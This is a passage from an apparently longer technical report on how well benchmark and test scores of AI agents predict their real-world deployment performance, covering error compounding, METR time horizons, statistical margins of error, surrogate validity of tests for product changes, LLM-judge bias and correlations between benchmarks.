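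The argument holds only if the agent never recovers from an error. If it errs on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five errors in time, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and the completion rate rises from 36% to 82%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the recent progress on METR's tasks to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Some errors can't be repaired, though. A bank's agent can correct a mistyped search, but it can't undo mailing a card to the wrong address.

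Multiplying the average step success rate over the steps in a task also assumes that errors are spread evenly over tasks. Suppose each task has 20 steps. In half the tasks every step succeeds, while in the other half each step fails 10% of the time. The average step success rate is 95%, and multiplying it over 20 steps gives an estimate that the agent completes 36% of tasks. In fact it completes all of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 56% overall.

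When one agent checks another, multiplying their error rates can underestimate how many mistakes get through if their errors are correlated. If an agent makes a mistake on 10% of cases and a reviewing agent misses 10% of mistakes, multiplication predicts an undetected mistake in 1% of cases. Pan and colleagues warn against this calculation because agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same cases.

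The remaining assumption is that a step is equally hard in a short task and in a long one. Zhao tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, an open model, 100 chains of 48 simple arithmetic steps in which each result feeds into the next calculation. Each chain also had a short version that stopped after the first 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The share of long runs with all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the second half had been no harder than the first.

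Most of the loss on the shared steps came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, lost about 32 points on the first 48 steps when the task grew to 96 steps, and the longer lists accounted for roughly half of this. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell to the level of the short version. Splitting a long job into parts may therefore help if someone or something can check the result at the split. The experiments involved no tools or customers, so they show only that the assumption can fail, and the effect could be quite different in size for a bank's agent.

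### Half-lives and time horizons

Researchers can use METR's data to study how success falls with task length in more realistic work. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, then runs agents on the same tasks, normally six times each. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work by how long it takes a person, and the agent is usually several times faster.

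Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. This chance is called the hazard. If it is constant, the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life, and its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h).

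Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks, because it would have to succeed on both days' work. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant hazard predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18 (quoted by tdo, 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*, an online forum thread). Under a constant hazard, GPT-5's 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes.

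Zhao's reanalysis covers more models. In the older of METR's two public data sets, the fitted curves put the 80% horizon above a quarter of the 50% horizon for 15 of 32 models. In Time Horizon 1.1, the larger suite that METR introduced in January 2026, this was true of only one model in 20. For the newer data, "a third" is therefore too high, and "less than a quarter" is accurate for nearly every model.

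Ord withdrew the constant-hazard assumption in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, the shape, that lets the hazard change over time. A shape of 1 gives a constant hazard, and a lower shape gives a hazard that falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a shape below 1, and most were around 0.6. The table applies the constant-hazard and Weibull curves to an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon.

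| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, Weibull curve with shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds |

The two curves agree exactly at 50% and differ by a factor of 17 at 99%. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that its 99% horizons are 20 times as long as the Weibull's. The data are not sufficient to determine which is right, so a bank that needs 99% success can't derive the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

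A second possible explanation for the falling hazard, which Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote, is that the tasks differ in their hazards. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half the tasks of each length and ten hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks, where a single constant hazard would predict 22%. The hazard seems to fall steeply, although it stays constant within each task. Zhao proves that curves like those for most of METR's models are compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within a task.

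Repeated runs can help separate these possibilities. If the hazard is constant, four successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a four-hour task. This holds even if tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. Another study of METR's data, which Zhao cites, found that this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.4 on average. Taken at face value, this means the hazard rises during a task.

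That conclusion is fragile too. In Zhao's main analysis, nine of the ten leading models in the newer data showed a rising hazard, but none did when Zhao used only tasks whose length METR had measured with people. The method also assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task, an assumption the arithmetic experiments contradicted. It is still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they proceed through a task. The half-life remains useful as a warning that the tasks an agent can complete 80% of the time are much shorter than those it can complete 50% of the time.

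Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI models, so going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

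The older tasks are also too easy to measure the best models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR began labeling all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models have to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

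### The margin of error

A bank's test suite is a sample of the requests its agent might receive, and another sample would give a different score. If N independent tasks produce a success rate p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/N),

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For 50 tasks, the size of τ-bench's airline part, and a success rate of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the interval runs from about 69% to 91%.

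Comparing two agents takes many more tasks, because both scores are uncertain and the difference between them is usually small. Suppose the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting that one agent succeeds 85% of the time and another 80%, using the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of tasks each agent needs is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05²,

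or about 900. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tasks.

*ReliabilityBench* concludes that a simple agent design, ReAct, withstands stress better than Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reflects on its failures. When the benchmark reworded requests most heavily, ReAct passed 90.0% of its runs and Reflexion passed 86.3%. Each design had 80 runs in that condition, spread over 20 tasks, so the difference amounts to three runs. That is smaller than the margin of error on the difference, which would be about ten points even if all 80 runs were independent.

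The standard formula for the margin of error fails when an agent makes no mistakes. It gives an agent that passes 50 tasks out of 50 a margin of zero, although the true failure rate could easily be a few per cent. A better method is to find the failure rate f at which the agent would have only a 5% chance of passing all N runs, by solving (1 − f)^N = 0.05. This gives an upper limit of about 6% for 50 runs and about 1% for 300. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives roughly the same result. If the bank handles 10,000 missing cards a month, 300 faultless test runs are still compatible with 100 failures a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs without a failure, so a test of ordinary size can't show that an error with serious consequences is rare enough.

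### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

Running 50 tasks eight times each produces 400 results, but these can be less informative than results from 400 different tasks. Going from one run per task to eight would shrink the erratic agent's margin of error from 11 points to 4, because its repeated runs are fully independent. The selective agent's margin would stay at 11 points, since it gets the same result every time it repeats a task.

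The general formula is

standard error = √((B + W/n)/N),

for N tasks with n runs each. B is the variance of the success probability between tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the W part. For an agent halfway between the erratic and the selective one, 50 tasks with eight runs each give a margin of about eight points. If the bank only wants to estimate pass@1 and has enough cases, it should spend its 400 runs on 400 different tasks. It needs repeats to measure pass^k. They also make sense for a fixed list of past failures that the bank wants to prevent, since then it isn't trying to generalise to other tasks.

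Tasks may also resemble one another. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and Nguyen and Fithian treat the family as the unit when they calculate their intervals. If a bank writes ten versions of a case about a card lost abroad, counting them as ten independent tasks instead of one cluster would make its result look too precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this kind of correction and other standard methods from experimental statistics to language model testing.

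Comparing agents on the same tasks gives much more precise results than testing them on separate ones. Some tasks are hard for every agent, and this shared difficulty cancels out when agents are compared task by task. Suppose a new version of an agent solves tasks the old one failed in 8% of all cases, and fails tasks the old one solved in 3%. Success rises from 80% to 85%, but the results differ on only 11% of tasks. Detecting this improvement takes about 340 tasks if both versions attempt the same ones, or 900 per version if they attempt separate ones. The saving is smaller for agents that succeed on very different tasks.

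*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) makes a paired comparison between a new agent design and a strong baseline, using three runs of each τ²-Bench task. To calculate a confidence interval for the difference in success rates, it draws tasks at random with replacement until it has as many as the original test, keeps all the runs of both agents for each task drawn, and recalculates the difference. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Drawing individual runs instead would separate runs of the same task and usually make the interval too narrow.

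Even paired tests need many tasks to detect the small changes that teams make most often. If a revised prompt repairs 2% of tasks and breaks 3%, the success rate falls by one percentage point. Detecting that fall with a single run per task would take nearly 4,000 tasks.

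## What must hold for a test to predict deployment

Running a test more times reduces random error but doesn't make the test more like the job. A precise score can still mislead a bank if the test's mix of cases differs from the mix its customers bring, or if higher scores don't come with better results for customers.

### The mix of cases

Suppose agent A succeeds on 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones, while agent B succeeds on 90% and 70%. The proportion of hard cases determines which agent has the higher average success rate.

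| Share of hard cases | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 88% |
| 30% | 80% | 84% |

Agent A scores higher than agent B if fewer than one case in six is hard, and B scores higher if more are. A bank where 30% of cases are hard would wrongly choose agent A if it relied on a test where only 10% are hard, however many times the testers ran it.

*Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) shows that the weight given to different queries can change which method scores best. It tests methods of finding skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent can load for a particular job. One method scored best when a large group of queries had no weight in the average, and another scored best when that group had at least half the weight, even though each method's answers stayed the same.

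General benchmarks are likely to have the wrong mix of tasks for a bank. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks with the work people do in 1,016 US occupations. The benchmarks centre on programming, while most jobs and most economic value are in other kinds of work.

A benchmark that gives every kind of case equal weight can still understate the errors users meet. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats an AI model as reliable near the tasks it knows and unreliable in the gaps between them. He compares this to a bridge with one span of two metres and one of eight. The average span is five metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long one, so the average the walker experiences is 6.8 metres. In the same way, users' requests fall more often into wide gaps, while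 the benchmark counts each gap once. This argument is theoretical, and real requests may cluster where a model is strong.

A tailored test has the right mix of cases if the bank draws them at random from recent requests. If the bank has added extra hard cases, such as the changed addresses in the earlier example, it can reweight the results by multiplying the success rate on each type of case by that type's share of live requests and adding up the products. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard cases, A would score 70% and B 80%. If only 10% of live requests are hard, reweighting gives A 90% and B 88%, so A is ahead again.

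*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this kind of correction. Results within each type of case must be the same in the test as in use, and the test must cover every type that occurs in use. The first condition fails if, for example, the test's hard cases involve long documents while the bank's involve customers who can't remember when they last had the card. SWE-bench fails the second because it contains no lost-card cases, so no weighting of its tasks can show how an agent handles one.

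*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) reweights individual prompts instead of types. It estimates how likely each coding prompt is in an old benchmark and in a new one, and uses the ratio to predict a model's score on the new one from its old results. The method relies on the mix of prompts determining the average score for a fixed model and metric. An agent's success also depends on its tools and on how customers reply, so matching the opening requests isn't enough to predict how it will do in deployment.

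Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If only 10 of 100 test cases are hard but 30% of live requests are, the margin of error for agent B is about 10 points. It would be about 7 if 30 of the test cases were hard.

### Why a good grader is not enough

The right mix of test tasks helps forecast how well agents will perform and how they will rank, but it isn't enough to forecast changes in performance. In October 2026, Schultzberg distinguished four claims people make when they call a test valid.

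| Claim | What it compares | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Output level | Single outputs | The judge and people give the same verdicts |
| Cross-system level | Models | The test and people rank models alike |
| Unit level | Users within one experiment | The score accounts for the whole effect on each user's outcome |
| Trial level | Changes to the product | Changes that gain more on the test also gain more for users |

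A decision to release a change depends on the trial-level claim, which is that a change's effect on the test score predicts its effect on the outcome in deployment. Schultzberg calls this trial-level surrogacy because the test score stands in for the outcome. The idea comes from medicine, where a marker that correlates with survival across patients may still fail to predict which drugs prolong life.

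A judge's agreement with human labels supports only claims about the agent's outputs. Suppose a judge always agrees with a bank's staff on whether a reply explains a cancellation clearly, and a revised prompt makes 5% more replies clear. The judge will measure that improvement correctly, but customers may still call back as often as before because most were calling about late cards.

The unit-level claim seems closer to what the bank needs, but Schultzberg proves that it is neither sufficient nor necessary. For example, a test might reward short replies. One revision could shorten them by cutting filler, which helps customers, and another by cutting instructions that customers need, which harms them. Within each experiment, reply length could account for the entire effect on customers, yet a better score would not predict whether the next revision will help. In the proof, every change raises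 the score, but half of the changes help users and half harm them, regardless of the size of the gain.

The other half of the proof describes a test on which every change has the same average effect as it has on users. Each user's score is noisy, however, so knowing which version she had still helps predict her outcome even when her score is known. The unit-level claim therefore fails, but the team can safely use the test to choose changes.

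### From a gain on the test to a gain for users

To check the trial-level claim against its past changes, a team takes the live effects from A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new version and others the old one. Schultzberg illustrates the calculation with invented figures for a support agent and 200 past changes:

- True effects on the test score average 0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.
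- True effects on the share of problems resolved average 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3.
- The squared correlation between the two, R², is 0.6, so the effects on the test account for 60% of the variation in the effects on users.

The team sees only estimates of these effects, with a standard error of 1 point on the test and 0.3 points in the A/B tests. Real differences between changes make up 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of the variance that the team observes on the test, and 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5 of the variance in the live results. The R² it observes is therefore

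0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that saw 0.24 might throw away a useful test. The team can correct the estimate by subtracting the noise from both variances before calculating R². Schultzberg simulated records of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. On average, the uncorrected estimate was 0.37 too low and the corrected one was 0.03 too high. The corrected estimate's typical error in a single record was 0.17.

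The correction can also make a test look more predictive than it is. If the team scores the same live conversations for both measurements, the errors in the two measurements may be correlated, and a correlation of 0.3 raises the estimated R² from 0.6 to 0.86. If the record includes only changes that passed an earlier informal check, the estimate can reach 1.

For a new change that gains x points on the test, the expected effect on users is

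m(x) = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5).

The 0.05 and the 0.5 are averages over past changes. The slope is the covariance of the true effects, 0.465, divided by the variance of the observed test gains, 5. Noise in the test increases that variance, which flattens the slope. The actual effect varies around m(x) with a standard deviation of 0.216. A test gain of 3 points gives an expected effect of 0.28 points, which is 1.3 standard deviations above zero, so under a normal distribution the actual effect has about a 10% chance of being negative.

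| Gain on the test (points) | Expected gain in problems resolved (points) | Chance of no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 10% |
| 3.8 | 0.36 | 5% |

If the bank gets 10,000 requests a month, a 3-point gain on the test means it solves about 28 more of them. An effect this small takes a long time to measure. With a resolution rate of around 80%, an A/B test needs about 36,000 customers per version to reach a standard error of 0.3 points. Each of the 200 experiments assumed in the example would therefore take the bank seven months.

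### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg uses these probabilities in a decision rule. The team first chooses how much risk it will accept. It ships a change without a live A/B test if the chance of no benefit is at or below that level, drops the change if the chance of a benefit is at or below that level, and otherwise runs the test.

With an accepted risk of 10%, the rule is to ship changes that gain at least 2.94 points and reject those that lose at least 3.02. This decides 20% of changes, and the rest still need an A/B test. With a 5% risk, the shipping threshold rises to 3.79 points and the rule decides just under 10% of changes. Most shipped changes are well above the threshold, so the share of them that bring no benefit is only about half the accepted risk.

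The share of changes the rule can settle depends heavily on the test's quality. At a 10% risk, it settles 43% of changes if R² is 0.9 but only 3% if R² is 0.3. The rule is also less reliable when a team has to estimate the averages and variances from its own record. In simulations that set a 5% limit on the share of shipped changes with no benefit, the share exceeded the limit in 13% of records with 200 changes and in 20% of records with 100.

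The limit also applies equally to all harmful changes, so a revision that slightly lowers the resolution rate counts the same as one that makes the agent skip identity checks. The bank would need separate limits for severe failures.

### A judge that treats the two versions differently

An LLM judge can make this rule unreliable even if the judge is accurate overall. Suppose the old version handles 63% of the test cases correctly and the new one 65%. The judge marks 90% of correct replies as correct and 95% of wrong replies as wrong. If those rates hold for both versions, the observed gain is 1.7 points instead of 2. The forecast is no weaker if every change's gain shrinks by the same 15%, provided the team uses the same scale throughout.

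Now suppose the judge passes only 87% of the new version's correct replies, perhaps because it penalises their style. Overall, it passes 58.55% of the old version's replies and 58.30% of the new version's, so a real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Adding test cases would narrow the margin of error around this wrong result without correcting it.

The remedy is to have people label replies from both versions and correct each pass rate separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise estimates a judge's error rates from human labels. The corrected rate is

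(pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of correct replies that the judge recognises and specificity is the share of wrong ones. For the new version, this gives (0.583 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.87 + 0.95 − 1), or 65%. But measuring the difference in sensitivity to within 3 points takes about 870 correct replies from each version. Where the bank can compare final database states, it avoids this expense.

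### Why the rule needs random audits

Once the rule is in use, the team no longer learns how the changes it ships based on test results affect users. Its developers may learn what raises test scores, and large gains on the test may stop helping users. The remaining A/B tests cover only changes with moderate test results, where this problem may barely show.

Schultzberg simulated such a breakdown with a promised risk of 10%. After the breakdown, 31% of shipped changes brought no benefit, or about six harmful releases per period. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. Also running A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes that would otherwise have shipped without one raised detection to 96%, typically three or four periods after the problem began.

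Audits have to be assigned at random, because developers who choose what to audit may leave out the changes they feel sure about. Auditing at this rate also brings back many of the live experiments that the test let developers skip. In the earlier example, only about 8% of all changes would still ship without a live experiment. However, an audit can run alongside the release without delaying it.

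### What real records show

Schultzberg tried the method on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of 32,487 experiments in which a media site showed visitors different headlines for the same article. The analysis used part of the archive and excluded headlines that too few people saw and tests from a period when randomisation had failed, which left 183 headline changes. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly readers could tell from each headline what they would get, and the live outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

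Noise would reduce R² by only about a third, and even after correction R² was just 0.023. The shipping threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so the rule sent every change to an A/B test. Schultzberg chose a test of clarity to predict clicks, but a headline may attract clicks by being unclear. The result therefore shows that the rule can prevent an unsuitable test from deciding what ships, but not that tests in general fail to predict live results.

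A test built to predict the live outcome can do better. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, asked the same model to predict click rates for headlines from the archive. Across 417 experiments, phrasing a headline as a question lowered the real click rate by 0.12 percentage points. The model also predicted a drop, but only 39% as large. Calibrating its predictions against real clicks with the two more flexible methods raised this to between 62% and 68%, and chance could explain the remaining gap. This result is an average for one type of change and doesn't show that the model can predict which individual headlines will do better.

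Headlines are also much simpler than agents. A reader sees one line of text and clicks or doesn't, while a bank's customer has a conversation with a system that can cancel her card. The archive is useful for trying out the method, but its R² can't be assumed to hold for a support agent.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) provides evidence from a task closer to agent work. It compares offline and live results for 20 versions of a model that suggests code edits as a programmer types, using five offline tests and analysing two phases of development separately. Higher scores on the test that simulated editing sessions went with more accepted suggestions (rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.05 in the two phases), but more strongly with more dismissed ones (0.84 and 0.60). Another measure, the number of times the model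 suggested nothing, correlated positively with the amount of code that users kept in the first phase and negatively in the second.

The most consistent result came from a test that estimates how often users will accept or reject suggestions. A better ratio on this test correlated with fewer dismissals in both phases (−0.71 and −0.45). None of the correlations was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons, and each is based on at most ten experiments. They also include measurement noise, so the true relationships may be stronger. The model doesn't call tools, but the record includes changes with both an offline and a live result, which is what Schultzberg asks for.

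There is even less data for support agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between simulated and live scores at Nubank, but it compares only four versions of an agent, and LLM judges gave both sets of scores. With four data points, that result is compatible with almost any true correlation.

Whether a test predicts deployment also depends on which live outcome is measured. In an experiment at the retailer OTTO, *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) found that one offline measure of product recommendations predicted more clicks but a lower purchase rate.

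### Whether future changes resemble past ones

All these calculations assume that the next change belongs to the same population as the changes in the record. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the analysis. A record that mixes prompt revisions with model replacements can violate it. He constructs two groups of changes, one that lowers both the test score and the user measure by 3 points on average and one that raises both by 3. Combined, the groups have an R² of 0.81, even though test gains and user gains are unrelated within each group.

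This weakens a common argument for general benchmarks. If models range from very weak to very strong, a benchmark's rankings may closely match users' preferences only because strong models do better on everything. That match helps a bank avoid a very weak model, but it doesn't show that the benchmark can detect whether a revised prompt will help.

Separating the groups solves the problem only if the team knows what they are. In one simulation, a fifth of all changes came from a hidden group with a weaker link between the test and the outcome. Of the changes shipped under the rule, 26% brought no benefit, although the rule was supposed to limit that share to 10%. Separating the groups also leaves less data for each one. The 183 headline changes, for example, fell into ten classes of 9 to 27 changes each.

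The link may also change as an agent improves. Under the formula, a point on the test is always worth the same to users, but *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) found in simulations that further offline gains brought smaller and smaller live gains. One reason, given in *Learning to Match* (2018), is that better models differ from their predecessors on fewer cases, which leaves less room for a live effect.

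Customers' requests also change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that models tended to do worse after deployment the more users' prompts differed from the data developers had tuned the models on. If the mix of familiar requests changes, the bank can correct for it by updating the weight it gives each kind of request. For a new kind of request, it needs new test cases and at least some live results, because the old record contains nothing comparable.

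## Do scores on one test predict scores on another?

Few teams have records that link test results to live results, but public leaderboards hold scores for hundreds of models on dozens of tests. Researchers can use these scores to check whether models that do well on one test also do well on another. If they usually do, a bank could learn a good deal about its missing-card agent from existing tests.

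### Scores that rise together

A rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, which is a surprisingly small difference.

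One explanation is a common capability factor, a single underlying quantity that raises a model's scores on every test. Psychologists have long used the same idea to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five older tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Those tests involve no tools, but according to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto showed in 2024 that a few factors of this kind could also predict agent performance.

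The best-known current measure of the factor is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this single number matches models' actual scores on 39 benchmarks very well. The index's median correlation with individual benchmarks is 0.90, though this is partly because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks. The lowest correlation is 0.46.

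The variation left after removing the main dimension also has a pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the index, describes a second dimension that separates models with strong coding but weak vision and mathematics from the rest. This dimension is called "Claudiness" because the profile is common among Claude models. Two models with the same index value can therefore perform differently on a particular job.

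Zhu's own analysis, the most relevant to agents, covers 96 model configurations (one model at one effort setting) that all had scores on the same 12 benchmarks. A single operator ran every test with the same software. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For four tests of tool use or professional work, a plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance. One of the four, τ³-Banking, comes from Shi and colleagues' simulated bank.

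The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. If models' scores on a bank's own test had a standard deviation of 15 points, the forecast would typically miss by about 7 points. That is accurate enough to rule out weak models but not to choose between two strong ones. Summarizing the scores with three factors instead of one average raised the share of variance explained from 77% to 81%. In both cases, the predictors for each work-like test included the other three work-like tests, so Zhu's figures don't measure how well purely academic tests would predict the results.

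### Agent scores from tests without agents

*PACE* covers that harder case by predicting scores on four agent benchmarks from results on individual questions in 19 cheaper tests that need no agent. These tests cover skills such as general knowledge, planning, instruction following and single tool calls. The four benchmarks are GAIA and three software benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (whose bug reports include images) and SWT-bench (where agents write tests that expose a bug).

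The method starts with the results of 14 models on about 44,000 questions. It sets one model aside and uses the other 13 to choose 100 questions for each target. Some are the questions whose results rank the models most nearly as the target does. Others must also contribute strongly to the main patterns in the full table of results. A regression then converts a model's answers to the 100 questions into a predicted score on the target. The method uses this to predict the score of the excluded model, and repeats the whole process with each of the 14 models set aside in turn.

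This leave-one-out check is essential because, with 44,000 questions and 13 models, many questions will match the target by chance. The lasso, a standard regression method, produced predictions with an average rank correlation of 0.99 with the true scores when it was fitted to all the models, but only 0.46 for models left out of the fitting. *PACE* did much better on left-out models.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
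|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

An error of 2.1 points on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence that a method predicts well, because the lasso missed by only 2.8 points there with a rank correlation of 0.15. The 14 models' scores evidently lie so close together that even a poor method will have a small error. The rank correlations are also uncertain. With 14 models, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.67 at roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

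The chosen questions are often very unlike the test they are used to predict. SWE-bench Verified consists of text-only programming tasks, yet 63 of the 100 questions used to predict its scores come from two tests of visual puzzles and web pages. They were chosen because they separate strong models from weak ones. This supports the idea of a common factor, but a new model that writes excellent code and reads images badly, the profile Epoch found among Claude models, could get a prediction that is much too low.

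A full run of an agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars, and the 100 questions cost less than 1% of that, so the method is useful for deciding which models to test in full. But choosing the questions requires the scores of a dozen or so models on the target itself, so a bank that wanted to predict results on its own suite would first have to build the suite and run many models on it. All four targets also used the same scaffold, OpenHands, and the method may not work as well with others.

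### Evidence that general scores predict little

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares models' scores on five general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and the shop and airline parts of τ²-Bench. The correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 points.

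Their alternative is a set of questions made from successful agent runs. A question might show the first steps of a software repair and ask which plan should come next, with wrong options taken from later steps of the same run. Scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with scores on SWE-bench Verified. Even the web research questions showed this correlation, so the advantage didn't come only from sharing a subject with the benchmark. However, several models in the first comparison are missing from the second, so the two sets of correlations don't describe the same group of models.

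The other discouraging result comes from Exgentic, a project by Bandel and colleagues. It found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six varied agent benchmarks, according to *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026). Bandel and colleagues concluded that current agent designs suit particular kinds of task and do not generalise robustly. But the range includes Epoch's median of 0.73, so the correlations are compatible with a common factor that predicts some tests well and others poorly.

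### Why the studies disagree

A difference in the models tested may help explain the gap between *PACE* and *APTBench*. In *APTBench*, Qin and colleagues took the general scores from base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, and the agent scores from the finished versions. Developers do much of the work of turning a model into an agent between those two stages. The low correlations therefore matter to a developer deciding how to train a base model, which is the use Qin and colleagues had in mind. They matter less to a bank, which can run both the general and the agent tests on the finished model.

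*APTBench* also compares at most 12 models, and sometimes fewer. With 12 models, two unrelated tests can easily show a correlation as strong as 0.57 in either direction, and a true correlation of 0.5 would fail a significance test more often than not. That most of the 20 coefficients are negative is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they all rest on the same few models. A single unusual model, such as GLM-4.5, which scored below 80 in school mathematics and near the top as an agent, lowers several coefficients at once. Such patterns can disappear when more models are compared. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), two agent-safety tests seemed to rank a small group of models in opposite orders, but the conflict disappeared in a panel of 18.

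A narrow range of ability lowers correlations even when there are plenty of models. Suppose two tests have a correlation r across all models, and a buyer looks only at a group whose scores on the first test are spread u times as widely. If the relationship is linear and equally tight throughout, the correlation within the group is

r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²).

If r is 0.8 across all models and a group's scores are spread only a quarter as widely, the correlation within that group, r′, is 0.32. A bank with a shortlist of three or four leading models is in this position. The high correlations on public leaderboards come partly from weaker models that would not make such a shortlist.

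Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of the tests' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this fall is very uncertain, and its interval includes zero, but models released around the same time still seem to differ in general ability.

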